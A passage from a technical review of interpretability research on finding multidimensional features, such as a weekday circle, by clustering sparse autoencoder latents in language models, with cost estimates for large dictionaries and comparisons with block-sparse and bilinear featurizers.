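Mistral's clusters contained no circle of years. One likely reason is that Mistral splits numbers into digits, so it has no single token for a year such as 1984, whereas GPT-2 has single tokens for many years.

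### Changing the day in Mistral

To test whether a model uses its weekday circle, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with all seven days and durations from one to seven days. Mistral answers 31 of the 49 prompts correctly. GPT-2 answers 8 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so this task can't show whether GPT-2 uses its circles.

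The intervention on the clustered plane has four steps:

1. Take Mistral's activation at the weekday token and project it onto the plane found by clustering. Fit a linear map from this plane to a unit circle, so that each day has a known angle.
2. Move the point to the position of a different day.
3. Replace the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that other traces of the original day can't supply the answer.
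4. Run the remaining layers and compare the model's scores for the two answers.

The scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The measure is the logit of the original correct answer minus the logit of the answer that is correct for the substituted day. If Friday replaces Monday in the prompt above, the correct answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday. A negative difference then means that the model gives Sunday a higher logit than Wednesday, as expected if it uses the plane to determine the day.

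Engels and colleagues compared the clustered plane with a probe that they had fitted directly to the layer 8 activations for the same prompts. They also applied both at layer 6 without refitting them. The averages were:

| Source of the plane | Applied at layer 8 | Applied at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering at layer 8 | -2.01 | -2.32 |
| Probe fitted at layer 8 | -2.58 | 0.03 |

A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so with the clustered plane at layer 8, the new answer is typically about 7.5 times as likely as the original one, compared with 13 times for the fitted probe. Mistral answers most of the prompts correctly, so before the intervention the original answer is usually more likely and the logit difference is negative. The change in the logit difference is therefore larger than its final value, and the plane's effect isn't 78% of the probe's, even though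 its final logit difference is.

At layer 6, the fitted probe no longer works. Its average difference of 0.03 is what one would expect if the intervention erased the day without replacing it. Every pair of days occurs in both directions, so the differences would cancel exactly if the model had no information about the day. With the clustered plane, the new answer is about ten times as likely as the original.

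This is good evidence for the plane because Engels and colleagues found it in ordinary text, before they used any of these prompts. They needed labelled prompts only to work out where each day lies in the plane. The probe could choose a plane from the five directions in which the layer 8 activations for these prompts vary most. It may have relied on directions that distinguish the days at layer 8 but mean something else two layers earlier. Each layer of the model adds to the vector it receives, so a direction the model really uses for weekdays should also work in neighbouring layers.

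The test covers one plane in one model. Engels and colleagues didn't try a plane from an unrelated cluster, which would have been a useful control. They also intervened on months, and on both tasks in Llama 3 8B, but used fitted probes for those interventions. With a fitted probe at layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the point over a grid of angles and distances from the centre, including positions where no real activations lie. The model's answer depended on the angle, which supports the view that the model represents the day as a position around a circle.

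### Related words in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Other searches have found many interpretable groups, though it is less clear how many of them are multidimensional features. When researchers ran HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, it labelled most latents as noise. The share of latents assigned to a cluster peaked at about 35% in one layer of GPT-2 and was below 10% in every layer of Gemma.

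The clusters that remained were often easy to understand. One in layer 5 of GPT-2 had eight latents, for the days of the week and the word "yesterday", and a plot of their decoder vectors resembled the circle that Engels and colleagues had found. This is useful confirmation because the algorithm and layer were different, but the SAEs came from the same collection. A plot of decoder vectors also shows nothing about positions between the days.

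Another cluster had 17 latents for compass directions, such as "northern", "southern" and "Western". The researchers reported only a group of related words, though a circle could represent compass directions. The cluster came from the input to GPT-2's first layer, so it mostly reflects which words have similar starting vectors. A third cluster had five latents for different uses of the word "side", which may have no continuous quantity in common.

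Clarke and colleagues found a better candidate for a continuous feature when they clustered latents by co-activation. They linked latents whose Jaccard similarity exceeded a threshold, which they raised until no group had more than 200 latents. One group in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The last two fire together on phrases with meanings between "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens as the phrases go from "many of" to "almost all of".

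A reader can therefore tell roughly what the text says from the strengths of the two latents, which is better evidence than a shape in a plot. But two ordinary one-dimensional features could blend in the same way, and Clarke and colleagues note that most latents in their clusters are still interpretable individually. Another group, in GPT-2, covers the meanings of "how", from "how are you?" to "you don't realise how tough this is", and more likely reflects the word's ambiguity than a curve.

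These are case studies, so one can't calculate a yield from them. The method would also miss features whose latents rarely fire together, because a graph that keeps only high Jaccard similarities deletes the links between them. Clarke and colleagues found many pairs of latents that fire together much less often than chance predicts, as the latents of a shattered feature would.

### Searches in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B

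Two searches from 2026 covered larger models. Levinson looked for simplexes in Gemma 2 9B with k-subspace clustering, which assigns each latent to the nearest of several low-dimensional subspaces instead of comparing latents in pairs. Levinson first tested the method where the correct geometry was known, on a small model trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random and determines what it produces.

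In Gemma, five of the 13 selected clusters passed the prediction test described earlier. Because those 13 were already a shortlist, this rate isn't directly comparable to the much lower yields in GPT-2 and Mistral. Levinson describes the result as preliminary evidence.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and reported four finds: temperature, colours, political bias and scientific uncertainty. Neither their paper nor Goodfire's summary includes the number of communities the search produced or the number the researchers inspected, so the yield is unknown.

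Evidence from outside the search also supports the temperature and colour features. Sentences with known temperatures or colours form clear shapes in Llama's activations, and moving an activation along those shapes changes what the model writes. For temperature, Bhalla and colleagues took the activation of a sentence near the middle of the range and moved it in small steps towards colder or hotter sentences. The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. The same procedure worked for ages, years and days.

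The researchers derived the paths for these interventions from labelled sentences. The interventions support the claim that Llama uses a temperature manifold, but they don't test whether the cluster's latents span it. The weekday experiment in Mistral is stronger in this respect because it intervened in the plane found by clustering.

Political bias has weaker support, because Bhalla and colleagues found the same scale in labelled texts but didn't use it to steer the model. For scientific uncertainty, they had neither labels nor an intervention. The community appears to represent how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes, but they present this as a hypothesis from the search. One could test it by writing sentences with stated error margins from 0.1% to 50% and checking whether their activations fall in order along the proposed manifold.

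*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), by Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis, describes a related search in a different kind of autoencoder, in which each latent multiplies two linear functions of the activation. Dooms and Gauderis use only the decoder weights to compute how strongly each pair of latents interacts. They raise these values to the fourth power, which leaves only the largest, and look for latents with several partners of similar strength. They report that this finds manifolds reproducibly without running any text through the model. Their result doesn't show how well clustering works on ordinary SAE latents.

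### Why the searches found so few features

Engels and colleagues offer four possible reasons for finding so few features. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many features to find.

The inspection probably missed some features. Engels and colleagues coloured each point by the token it came from, which works well for weekdays because the token is the day. It would not work for the temperature sentences in the Llama study, because those activations all come from the last word, "outside". Every point would have the same colour, so the order would not be visible. Political bias and scientific uncertainty also depend more on context than on the current word.

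Engels and colleagues also coloured the points in the top-ranked GPT-2 clusters by the next token. In two clusters, one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B", this showed some grouping that the current token didn't explain. They suggest that these clusters might represent the model's predictions of what comes next, similar to the simplexes that Levinson later looked for.

Restricting the search to flat plots is a smaller problem than it seems, at least for the nine manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues labelled in Llama. They describe only three with shapes that clearly need more than a plane: years form a helix, colours form a bowl-shaped surface called a paraboloid, and places form a branching tree. Weekdays form a circle. The other five are temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political bias, which they list as lines or one-dimensional scales. A researcher who is looking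 for circles could easily overlook these, even in a plot with enough dimensions. (Some may also be straight enough to count as one-dimensional features.)

The clustering is probably also too weak. In Llama, the latents for one manifold overlap and respond to different parts of it, so a cluster can easily miss some of them. Weekdays and months are easier cases because they have few values, are common in text and correspond to single words.

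It is harder to say how much a better algorithm would help. The Ising search found features that Engels and colleagues had not reported, but it also used a newer model and a different SAE. Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising search with cosine similarity on only nine latents. Running both searches on all latents of the same SAE would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the model.

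The least likely explanation seems to be that multidimensional features are rare. All nine concepts Bhalla and colleagues chose had a recognisable shape in Llama's activations, and the five they used for steering affected the output. But they chose concepts that were likely to have such a shape, and wrote or collected texts that varied mainly in one respect. If a model represents temperature smoothly, its activations for sentences that differ mainly in temperature will trace a curve. The result shows that manifolds other than the calendar circles exist, but not what share of the model's features they make up.

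Some recent evidence suggests this share may be modest. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of one-dimensional features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE they tested, up to 131,072 latents.

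If most latents were at arbitrary positions on smooth curves, they would shift from one SAE to the next and fewer would match. The result is therefore evidence against the view that nearly everything is a tiled manifold, but there could still be many multidimensional features. The 30% that didn't match are about 1,200 latents in an SAE of that size, and some of the stable latents could also belong to a manifold. If a model represents weekdays as seven separate points on a circle, different SAEs would tend to place their latents at the same seven points. A middle layer of a language model may also differ from the output of an embedding model.

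Overall, weak clustering and difficult inspection seem to explain the low yield better than a lack of features does. But none of these searches has a reported recall rate, the share of a model's multidimensional features that it finds. Nobody has a complete list of those features, so the true rate can't be measured yet, but researchers could measure recall on a set of known manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues name three of their nine labelled manifolds among the communities that the Ising search recovered. They don't say whether it found the other six, which include the weekday circle.

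## What the search costs on millions of latents

The largest dictionary that Engels and colleagues searched has 65,536 latents. The largest SAE that Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet has 512 times as many. Some steps of the search would take about 512 times as much computation on that SAE, but any step that compares every latent with every other would take about 260,000 times as much.

### How large the dictionaries are

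*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, so SAEs of this size may become more common.

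Many of these latents are dead, which both papers define as not having fired in 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live latents in the largest Claude SAE, where 65% are dead, and about 15 million in the GPT-4 SAE, where only 7% are, so the GPT-4 SAE is the larger one to search. Removing the dead latents from the Claude SAE before clustering cuts the number of pairs by a factor of eight. This definition can also exclude latents that fire only rarely, since one that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that length.

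Outside researchers can't cluster either dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, and Gao and colleagues released a tool for viewing the GPT-4 SAE's latents but not the SAE itself. For open models, *Gemma Scope* (2024) has more than 30 million latents, but they are spread across over 400 SAEs, averaging about 75,000 each. Google DeepMind (2025) has since released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists dictionaries with up to about a million latents and generally recommends those with 64,000 or 256,000.

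### Comparing every pair of decoder vectors

A full matrix of cosine similarities between $m$ latents contains $m^2$ numbers, each taking four bytes in the usual 32-bit format. Computing it takes about $2m^2d$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in an activation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed $d$ for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the estimates below assume 4,096, as in Mistral 7B. They also assume that a modern data-centre GPU sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, which is a cautious figure.

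| Latents | Full matrix | Computing time on one GPU | Two nearest neighbours per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 GB | under 1 second | 0.4 MB |
| 65,536 | 17 GB | under 1 second | 1 MB |
| 1,048,576 | 4.4 TB | 90 seconds | 17 MB |
| 16 million | 1 PB | 6 hours | 256 MB |
| 33,554,432 | 4.5 PB | 26 hours | 537 MB |

The obstacle is memory, but a program doesn't need to store the whole similarity matrix. It can compare one block of decoder vectors with another, update each latent's two best matches so far, and discard the other similarities. Storing the two neighbours and their similarities takes 16 bytes per latent. For the largest Claude SAE, the whole nearest-neighbour graph would fit on a phone, although computing it would take about $10^{19}$ operations.

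This is also small compared with training the SAE. An encoder takes the dot product of each activation with $m$ vectors, and the neighbour search does the same for each of the $m$ decoder vectors. Comparing all pairs therefore takes about as much computation as encoding $m$ tokens. For the GPT-4 SAE, that is 16 million tokens, or 0.04% of the number used in training.

Finding the connected components of the full threshold graph doesn't take much memory either, because the program stores only one label per latent. When it finds a pair above the threshold, it merges the two latents' groups and discards the pair. For 34 million latents, the labels take 134 MB.

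Engels and colleagues suggest a hierarchical version, which gives the clusters at every threshold and needs slightly more memory. Storing the maximum spanning tree is enough. This is the set of links that connects all latents without loops and has the highest total similarity. It has $m-1$ links and would take about 400 MB.

### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

Researchers who don't have a suitable GPU, or who want to repeat the search many times, can reduce the number of comparisons with approximate nearest-neighbour search. Such methods first sort the vectors into groups that are likely to contain each other's neighbours. One of them, locality-sensitive hashing, works as follows:

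1. Draw 16 random hyperplanes through the origin. (A hyperplane divides the space in two, as a line divides a plane.) For each decoder vector, record which side of each hyperplane it is on. The 16 answers assign it to one of 65,536 buckets.
2. Compare each vector only with the others in its bucket.
3. Repeat with new hyperplanes, for example 100 times, and keep each latent's best matches.

With 34 million latents, an average bucket contains 512. Over 100 rounds, each latent has about 51,000 comparisons instead of 34 million.

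The method can miss neighbours because a hyperplane may pass between them. A random hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/180°$. The chance that the vectors share a bucket at least once in 100 rounds is therefore

$$1 - \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{\theta}{180°}\big)^{16}\Big)^{100}$$

| Latents in an evenly spaced ring | Angle between neighbours | Chance of comparing a neighbouring pair |
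|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60° | 14% |
| 8 | 45° | 63% |
| 12 | 30° | 99.6% |
| 24 | 15° | almost 100% |

With these settings, the search would find nearly every link in a ring of 12 latents but would usually break up a ring of six or eight, even if the threshold were low enough to keep it together. Using fewer hyperplanes or more rounds would find more links but require more comparisons. Other approximate methods, such as those that move from neighbour to neighbour through a graph, are often more efficient, but they can miss links too.

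A researcher can measure how many neighbours an approximate search misses by running an exact search for a random sample of latents. For 10,000 latents out of 34 million, this would take about half a minute on the GPU assumed above. It's best to report the share of neighbours found separately for each range of cosine similarity, because a good average can hide poor results for the widely spaced rings. For a single search, though, it's reasonable to use 26 hours of GPU time on an exact search of all the latents, which avoids missing links.

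### Why spectral clustering is harder

Engels and colleagues found spectral clustering difficult with 65,536 latents. They don't explain why, but memory is a plausible cause. The similarity matrix takes only 17 GB in 32-bit numbers, but many numerical libraries use 64-bit numbers by default, which doubles it to 34 GB. The matrix and a rescaled copy would then take 68 GB, more than the 64 GB that each of their clustering and plotting jobs had.

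Computing time is also a problem, because finding every eigenvector of an $m \times m$ matrix takes on the order of $m^3$ operations. That is about $3 \times 10^{14}$ for the Mistral SAE, which is feasible, but about $4 \times 10^{22}$ for the largest Claude SAE.

Spectral clustering needs only the leading eigenvectors, and an iterative eigensolver can find these without computing the rest. The simplest kind starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the components with the largest eigenvalues eventually make up most of the vector. If the graph is sparse, most entries of the matrix are zero and the solver can skip them. With two neighbours per latent, even 34 million latents have at most 67 million edges, so each multiplication takes very little time.

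But a sparse graph doesn't reduce the number of eigenvectors, which has to equal the number of clusters. If clusters contain 25 latents on average, as in the GPT-2 search, the Mistral SAE needs about 2,600 eigenvectors, which take 0.7 GB. By extrapolation, a dictionary with a million latents would need 42,000 eigenvectors and 176 GB, and the largest Claude SAE would need 1.3 million eigenvectors and 180 TB. The solver also has to keep the eigenvectors perpendicular to one another, or they would all converge on the same one. For the Claude SAE, making them perpendicular once would take the GPU about two weeks.

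Sparse graphs also tend to fall into many disconnected pieces. Each piece has its own leading eigenvector, so the solver would spend much of its time finding pieces that a search for connected components finds with very little computation. A more practical approach is to find the components first and run spectral clustering only inside those that are too large to be one feature. For a component with 1,000 latents, like the largest in the Mistral graph, the similarity matrix takes 4 MB. However, if the first step splits a ring across components, spectral clustering can't rejoin it.

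Louvain and Leiden don't compute eigenvectors, and their running time is usually roughly proportional to the number of edges, so it depends on the rule for choosing edges. In their study of preference data, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues kept the top 1% of all pairs, a number that grows with the square of the dictionary size. For 34 million latents, the same rule would keep about 5.6 trillion edges, which would take 68 TB at 12 bytes each. Keeping a fixed number of neighbours per latent makes the number of edges grow only linearly with dictionary size.

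### Counting joint firings

Measuring co-activation requires running text through the language model. Engels and colleagues needed about 60 hours to run one billion tokens through Mistral 7B and save the activations, and another 36 hours to train the SAEs on them. One layer's activations for a billion tokens take 8 TB when stored as 16-bit numbers. Large SAE projects have stored far more, about 20 pebibytes of activations for *Gemma Scope* and about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2.

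A researcher who only wants to cluster latents can discard the activations after encoding them and save which latents fired and how strongly. At 8 bytes per firing and 64 active latents per token, a billion tokens take 512 GB.

If $k$ latents fire on a token, the program has to update the counts of $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is 2,016 pairs for 64 latents. The Claude SAEs average fewer than 300 active latents per token, and 300 latents form about 45,000 pairs. Over a billion tokens, 64 latents per token would require about 2 trillion updates, and 300 would require about 45 trillion. At 100 million updates per second, these would take about six hours and five days, respectively.

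Storing the counts is harder, because a table with an entry for every pair would be as large as the similarity matrix. Most pairs of rare latents never fire together, so the program can leave those pairs out. It can also process one block of latents at a time and discard pairs with only a few joint firings before starting the next. But after discarding these pairs, it can no longer distinguish latents that exclude each other from latents that seldom fire together because each is rare.

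How much text a researcher needs depends on which of the two patterns they are looking for. Suppose two latents each fire on one token in 10,000. If they are independent, they fire together on one token in 100 million. In a sample of 10 million tokens, each latent fires about 1,000 times, and the expected number of joint firings by chance is 0.1. Twenty joint firings would therefore be strong evidence that the latents are related.

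To show that the latents exclude each other, the sample has to be large enough that they would probably fire together by chance if they were independent. In 500 million tokens, the expected number of joint firings is five, and the probability of none is 0.7%. That would be convincing for one pair, but a dictionary with 65,536 latents has 2.1 billion pairs. If all its latents were this rare and independent, about 14 million pairs would look exclusive by chance. Reducing this to one pair takes about 2.1 billion tokens.

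Rarer latents need much more text. If 300 of the largest Claude SAE's 12 million live latents fire on each token, an average latent fires on one token in 39,000, and two such latents fire on the same token by chance once in 1.5 billion tokens. By the same calculation, it would take about 49 billion tokens to rule out chance as the reason two latents never fire together, more than Gao and colleagues used to train their SAE. This figure is an extrapolation for latents with an average firing rate, and many fire less often. Detecting exclusion takes less text within a known context, such as testing the Monday and Tuesday latents on weekday tokens only.

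### Fitting an Ising model

The Ising method needs a coupling for every pair of latents. The published search on Llama 3.1 8B used a dictionary with 32,768 latents, which has 537 million pairs. A full matrix of couplings takes 4.3 GB. The published fitting procedure uses the L-BFGS optimiser, which stores several previous steps and gradients to compute the next step. Storing ten of each would take another 86 GB, and the total would fit in a large server's memory.

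The number of operations is also manageable because few latents are active at once. Predicting every latent from every other directly would take about a billion multiplications per token. But one can write the sum over all couplings as a constant for each latent plus a correction for the latents that fire. With 64 active latents, this reduces the number to about 2 million. The optimiser still has to go through the whole sample many times for each penalty strength.

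The direct fit is infeasible at 34 million latents. It would involve 560 trillion couplings, and the optimiser alone would need about 90 PB of memory, nearly as much as all the data stored for Gemma Scope 2.

One could instead fit each latent's couplings to only a limited number of chosen candidates. With 100 candidates each, 34 million latents would have 3.4 billion couplings, which would take 13 GB. Each latent's regression could also run on a separate machine, with the two estimates for each pair averaged afterwards.

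However, this would weaken the method's main advantage. The couplings can remove the association between dates and names in email headers only if the latent for email headers is among the candidates. A list based on the strongest co-activations might include it, but would leave out latents that never fire together. To also find shattered features, a researcher would need to add candidates another way, such as by choosing latents with similar decoder vectors.

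### Reconstructing the clusters

Engels and colleagues report that each cluster's reconstruction plot took less than 10 minutes for GPT-2 and less than 20 minutes for Mistral 7B. The roughly 2,000 Mistral plots therefore took at most about 670 job-hours.

If the number of clusters grew in proportion to the dictionary, the largest Claude SAE would have about 1.4 million. At 20 minutes per cluster, plotting them would take up to 460,000 job-hours, or 53 years on one machine. This rough estimate could be too high, because removing dead latents could cut it by about two-thirds, and a larger dictionary might have larger clusters instead of more of them. It could also be far too low, because the published pseudocode reruns the encoder for every cluster, and an encoder with 512 times as many latents takes about 512 times as long.

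Most of this work is unnecessary, since the latents' strengths don't depend on which cluster a researcher is looking at. A single shared pass is enough:

```
for each activation x in the sample:
    f = encoder(x)                      # once for all clusters
    for each cluster C with a latent that fires:
        add the strengths of C's latents to C's list
```

If 300 latents fire on a token, that token adds a point to at most 300 clusters. For 10 million tokens and 34 million latents, running the encoder once would take about eight hours on the GPU assumed above, and the lists would take up at most 24 GB. Running the encoder separately for each of the 1.4 million clusters would take about 1,200 years on the same GPU.

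The program can also find the points' principal components without building each point as a vector of 4,096 numbers. For a cluster of ten latents, it needs only two 10-by-10 tables, one of the covariances between the latents' strengths and one of the dot products between their decoder vectors.

In a sample of 10 million tokens, a cluster of ten average latents would have about 2,600 points if the latents rarely fire together. But a cluster of ten latents that each fire once in 10 million tokens would have about ten points, too few to show a shape. Rare features could therefore require a sample 100 times as large, which would take about a month of GPU time.

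### Inspecting the clusters

With a shared pass, inspection becomes the slowest step. At 30 seconds per plot, one person could inspect the 2,000 Mistral clusters in about 17 hours. By the extrapolation above, 1.4 million clusters would take 11,500 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

The automatic screen reduces the number of plots but adds computing time. Engels and colleagues report that measuring the mixture index took about one minute on a toy dataset. At that speed, scoring four planes for each of 1.4 million clusters would take 92,000 hours of computing. In a plane, a grid search over angles and offsets could replace the gradient-based search and should be much faster.

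In GPT-2, someone using the better of the two rankings would have had to inspect the top 28 of 1,000 clusters to find all three known circles. The same share of 1.4 million clusters is about 39,000 plots, or eight weeks of full-time work. This estimate is based on three circles in one model, and features that are harder to recognise could rank much lower.

Language models can do some of the reading. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe their clusters from random examples before browsing the examples themselves. A researcher can learn from such a description that a cluster is about temperature, but not whether its points lie along a curve. It might be more useful to sort the texts by their position along the proposed curve and ask the model whether anything changes steadily from one to the next.

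False positives also become a bigger problem with so many clusters. If a screen wrongly passed 1% of 1.4 million clusters, it would produce about 14,000 false candidates. Comparing the reconstructions with those from a second SAE could remove many of these before anyone looks at a plot. This would require training and clustering another SAE, but the comparison itself would add only one more shared pass over the text.

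## Clustering afterwards compared with learning the groups in training

Bhalla and colleagues object that clustering is a workaround because it starts from an SAE that has already been trained. An SAE's loss depends on the reconstruction error and on how many latents fire, or how strongly. Reordering the latents changes neither, so the loss doesn't reward keeping the latents of one manifold together, and the trained SAE doesn't record which ones belong together. Latents with mixed roles make this worse, and better clustering can't fix that because the roles are mixed within the latents themselves.

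The reply is that an SAE with a low reconstruction error still contains the manifold's shape, so clustering has a structure to detect. Bhalla and colleagues agree. In April 2026 they called grouping latents after training the best available tool until someone built a featurizer (a tool that splits activations into features, such as an SAE) for manifolds. Several of them published such a featurizer two months later.

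### How a block-sparse featurizer works

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), in which the decoder vectors come in $G$ blocks of $b$ vectors each. Every block has its own list of $b$ numbers, $z_g$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g\, z_g$$

where the columns of the matrix $D_g$ are the block's decoder vectors. This has the same form as the version of superposition that Engels and colleagues proposed, with one subspace per feature. The length $\|z_g\|$ measures how active the block is, and sparsity applies only to these lengths. Few blocks can be active on one input, but an active block can use all of its $b$ numbers freely.

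Fel and colleagues built three versions:

- The vanilla BSF computes all the numbers with a matrix and an offset, keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length and sets the others to zero.
- The Grassmannian BSF selects blocks in the same way, but the decoder vectors within a block must be perpendicular and have length 1. It also uses them as the encoder, so $z_g = \gamma D_g^\top x$, where $\gamma$ is a single learned number.
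- The Group Lasso BSF uses the vanilla encoder but has no fixed $k$. It shortens every block by a learned threshold $\theta_g$, which removes blocks shorter than the threshold, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$z_g \to \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\|z_g\|},\, 0\Big)\, z_g, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_{g} \|z_g\|$$

The unit circle shows why this penalty removes the reason for tiling. An ordinary SAE gets closer to the minimum total strength of 1 with each latent it adds. A block with two perpendicular decoder vectors represents the point at angle $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. This vector has length 1 everywhere on the circle, so the block already reaches the minimum, and more decoder vectors would not lower the penalty.

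This works only because a BSF has no ReLU. With a ReLU, the block could reach only a quarter of the plane, like two latents of an ordinary SAE. In the post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, removing the ReLU is the only implementation choice that Fel, Kowal and Byun say matters for all three versions. Some evidence comes from SMixAE, another autoencoder with multidimensional units, built for language models. When Fel and colleagues removed its rectifier and made it select blocks as a BSF does, the share of variance it recovered on synthetic manifolds rose from 0.71 to 0.85. They made both changes together, so the effect of removing the rectifier alone is unclear.

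The published code differs from this description in at least one way. According to *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), the released Group Lasso version keeps or removes whole blocks without shortening them. For example, a block with the values (3, 4) has length 5. With a threshold of 1, the formula above would shorten it to (2.4, 3.2), but the released code leaves it unchanged. Comparing results therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

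### What the blocks recover

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on 128 synthetic features in 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half curved shapes, with four features in each data point. They matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's contribution that block reconstructed. The three BSF versions averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for an SAE.

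The test used only as many of the SAE's best-fitting latents as the feature's subspace has dimensions. It therefore tested for capture, which SAEs were already known to fail at, and provides little evidence about clustering. For a circle, the test allowed two latents, but a clustering method could have put ten in the group.

Fel and colleagues also trained BSFs on real activations, mainly from the vision model DINOv3, and compared them by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. This total covers which blocks are active, their values and the remaining error. Blocks save the most bits on specifying which are active. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, but if each block has three vectors, identifying the same 48 vectors individually takes about 497. For the Grassmannian BSF, the total was lowest with two to four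 dimensions per block, and lower than for single directions at every setting tested. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow, so the best block size is only approximate.

They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each block used. The average levelled off at about three, so they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. They used stable rank, which divides the total variance in a block by the variance along its strongest direction. Stable rank would also be 3 if three unrelated one-dimensional features of equal strength shared a block, so the result doesn't show that the features are irreducible.

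The clearest result comes from the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Single neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations, while one block of 16 dimensions stayed active through the full 360 degrees. As the curve turned once, the block's output went around one plane once, a second plane twice and a third plane three times. These planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. In a control with matched noise, the second and third planes held almost none, so they aren't an artifact of the analysis. Keeping only the best plane of a cluster would have missed about 40% of this feature's variance.

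Fel and colleagues also found a block in DINOv3 that tracks the amount of sunlight on an object, whatever the object is. They found it by ranking blocks against known lighting in rendered scenes, so the search used labels. In the image generator SDXL, moving the activation within a "pretzel" block produced pretzels of different shapes, which is some evidence that the model uses the subspace.

None of these models is a language model. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language or video would fit poorly, because features there may be hierarchical or depend on time. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has since extended the method to models that control robots.

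### A direct comparison with clustering

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, compared blocks with clustering on synthetic data of the same kind. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with 256 blocks of three dimensions and an SAE with the same number of parameters, then grouped the SAE's latents by two methods based on firing statistics. They used one data set whose features occurred independently and another whose features tended to occur together.

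| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The numbers are again the average share of each feature's contribution that the method recovered. Grouping closed most of the gap between the SAE and the BSF when features were independent. Correlations between features hurt ValuePCA badly but hurt the partial correlation method much less. This is expected, because partial correlation holds the other latents fixed, as Ising couplings do.

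The test's setup favoured the BSF. Jerpelea and Ananthram set the number of active blocks to the true number of features per data point and the block size to the largest dimension of any feature, neither of which a researcher would know for a real model. They also report no results for Ising couplings or decoder similarity on this data. They had tried correlations and an Ising-style analysis on SAEs for real vision models "without great success", but they give no details.

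Even under these favourable conditions, the BSF split some features over two blocks, and changing the number of blocks didn't prevent it. When the BSF could use eight blocks per data point instead of four, every feature split. The two blocks were usually nearly perpendicular, and each covered directions that the other lacked. Comparing decoder vectors wouldn't reveal that such blocks belong together. Clustering by direction has the same difficulty with the latents of a captured feature.

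Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by changing how training selects blocks. Their rule goes through the blocks from the most active to the least and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. With this rule, the share of manifolds that the BSF recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data. They used ordinary selection to train their BSFs for the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, and most features in those BSFs were split among several blocks.

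### Bilinear autoencoders

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* takes a route between the two. Training encourages latents to interact, but the researcher still picks out the groups afterwards, from the weights alone. Each latent multiplies two linear functions of the activation:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

where $l_j$ and $r_j$ are learned vectors. The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of coordinates of $x$, not $x$ itself. Sums of such latents can describe curved shapes. For example, if one latent computes $x_1^2$ and another $x_2^2$, their sum is the same at every point of a circle around the origin.

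Dooms and Gauderis add a bottleneck to find latents that work together. A matrix $D$ compresses the 16,384 latents into 2,048 numbers, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct everything from these. Latents must therefore share space, which pushes training to exploit the ones that vary together or in opposite ways. Entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $D^\top D$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ interact during reconstruction.

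The search then looks for rows with several large entries. It raises each entry to the fourth power, which makes negative entries positive and reduces an entry half the size of the largest to a sixteenth of it. For the resulting row $v$, with $n$ entries, it computes the Hoyer density:

$$H(v) = \frac{\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

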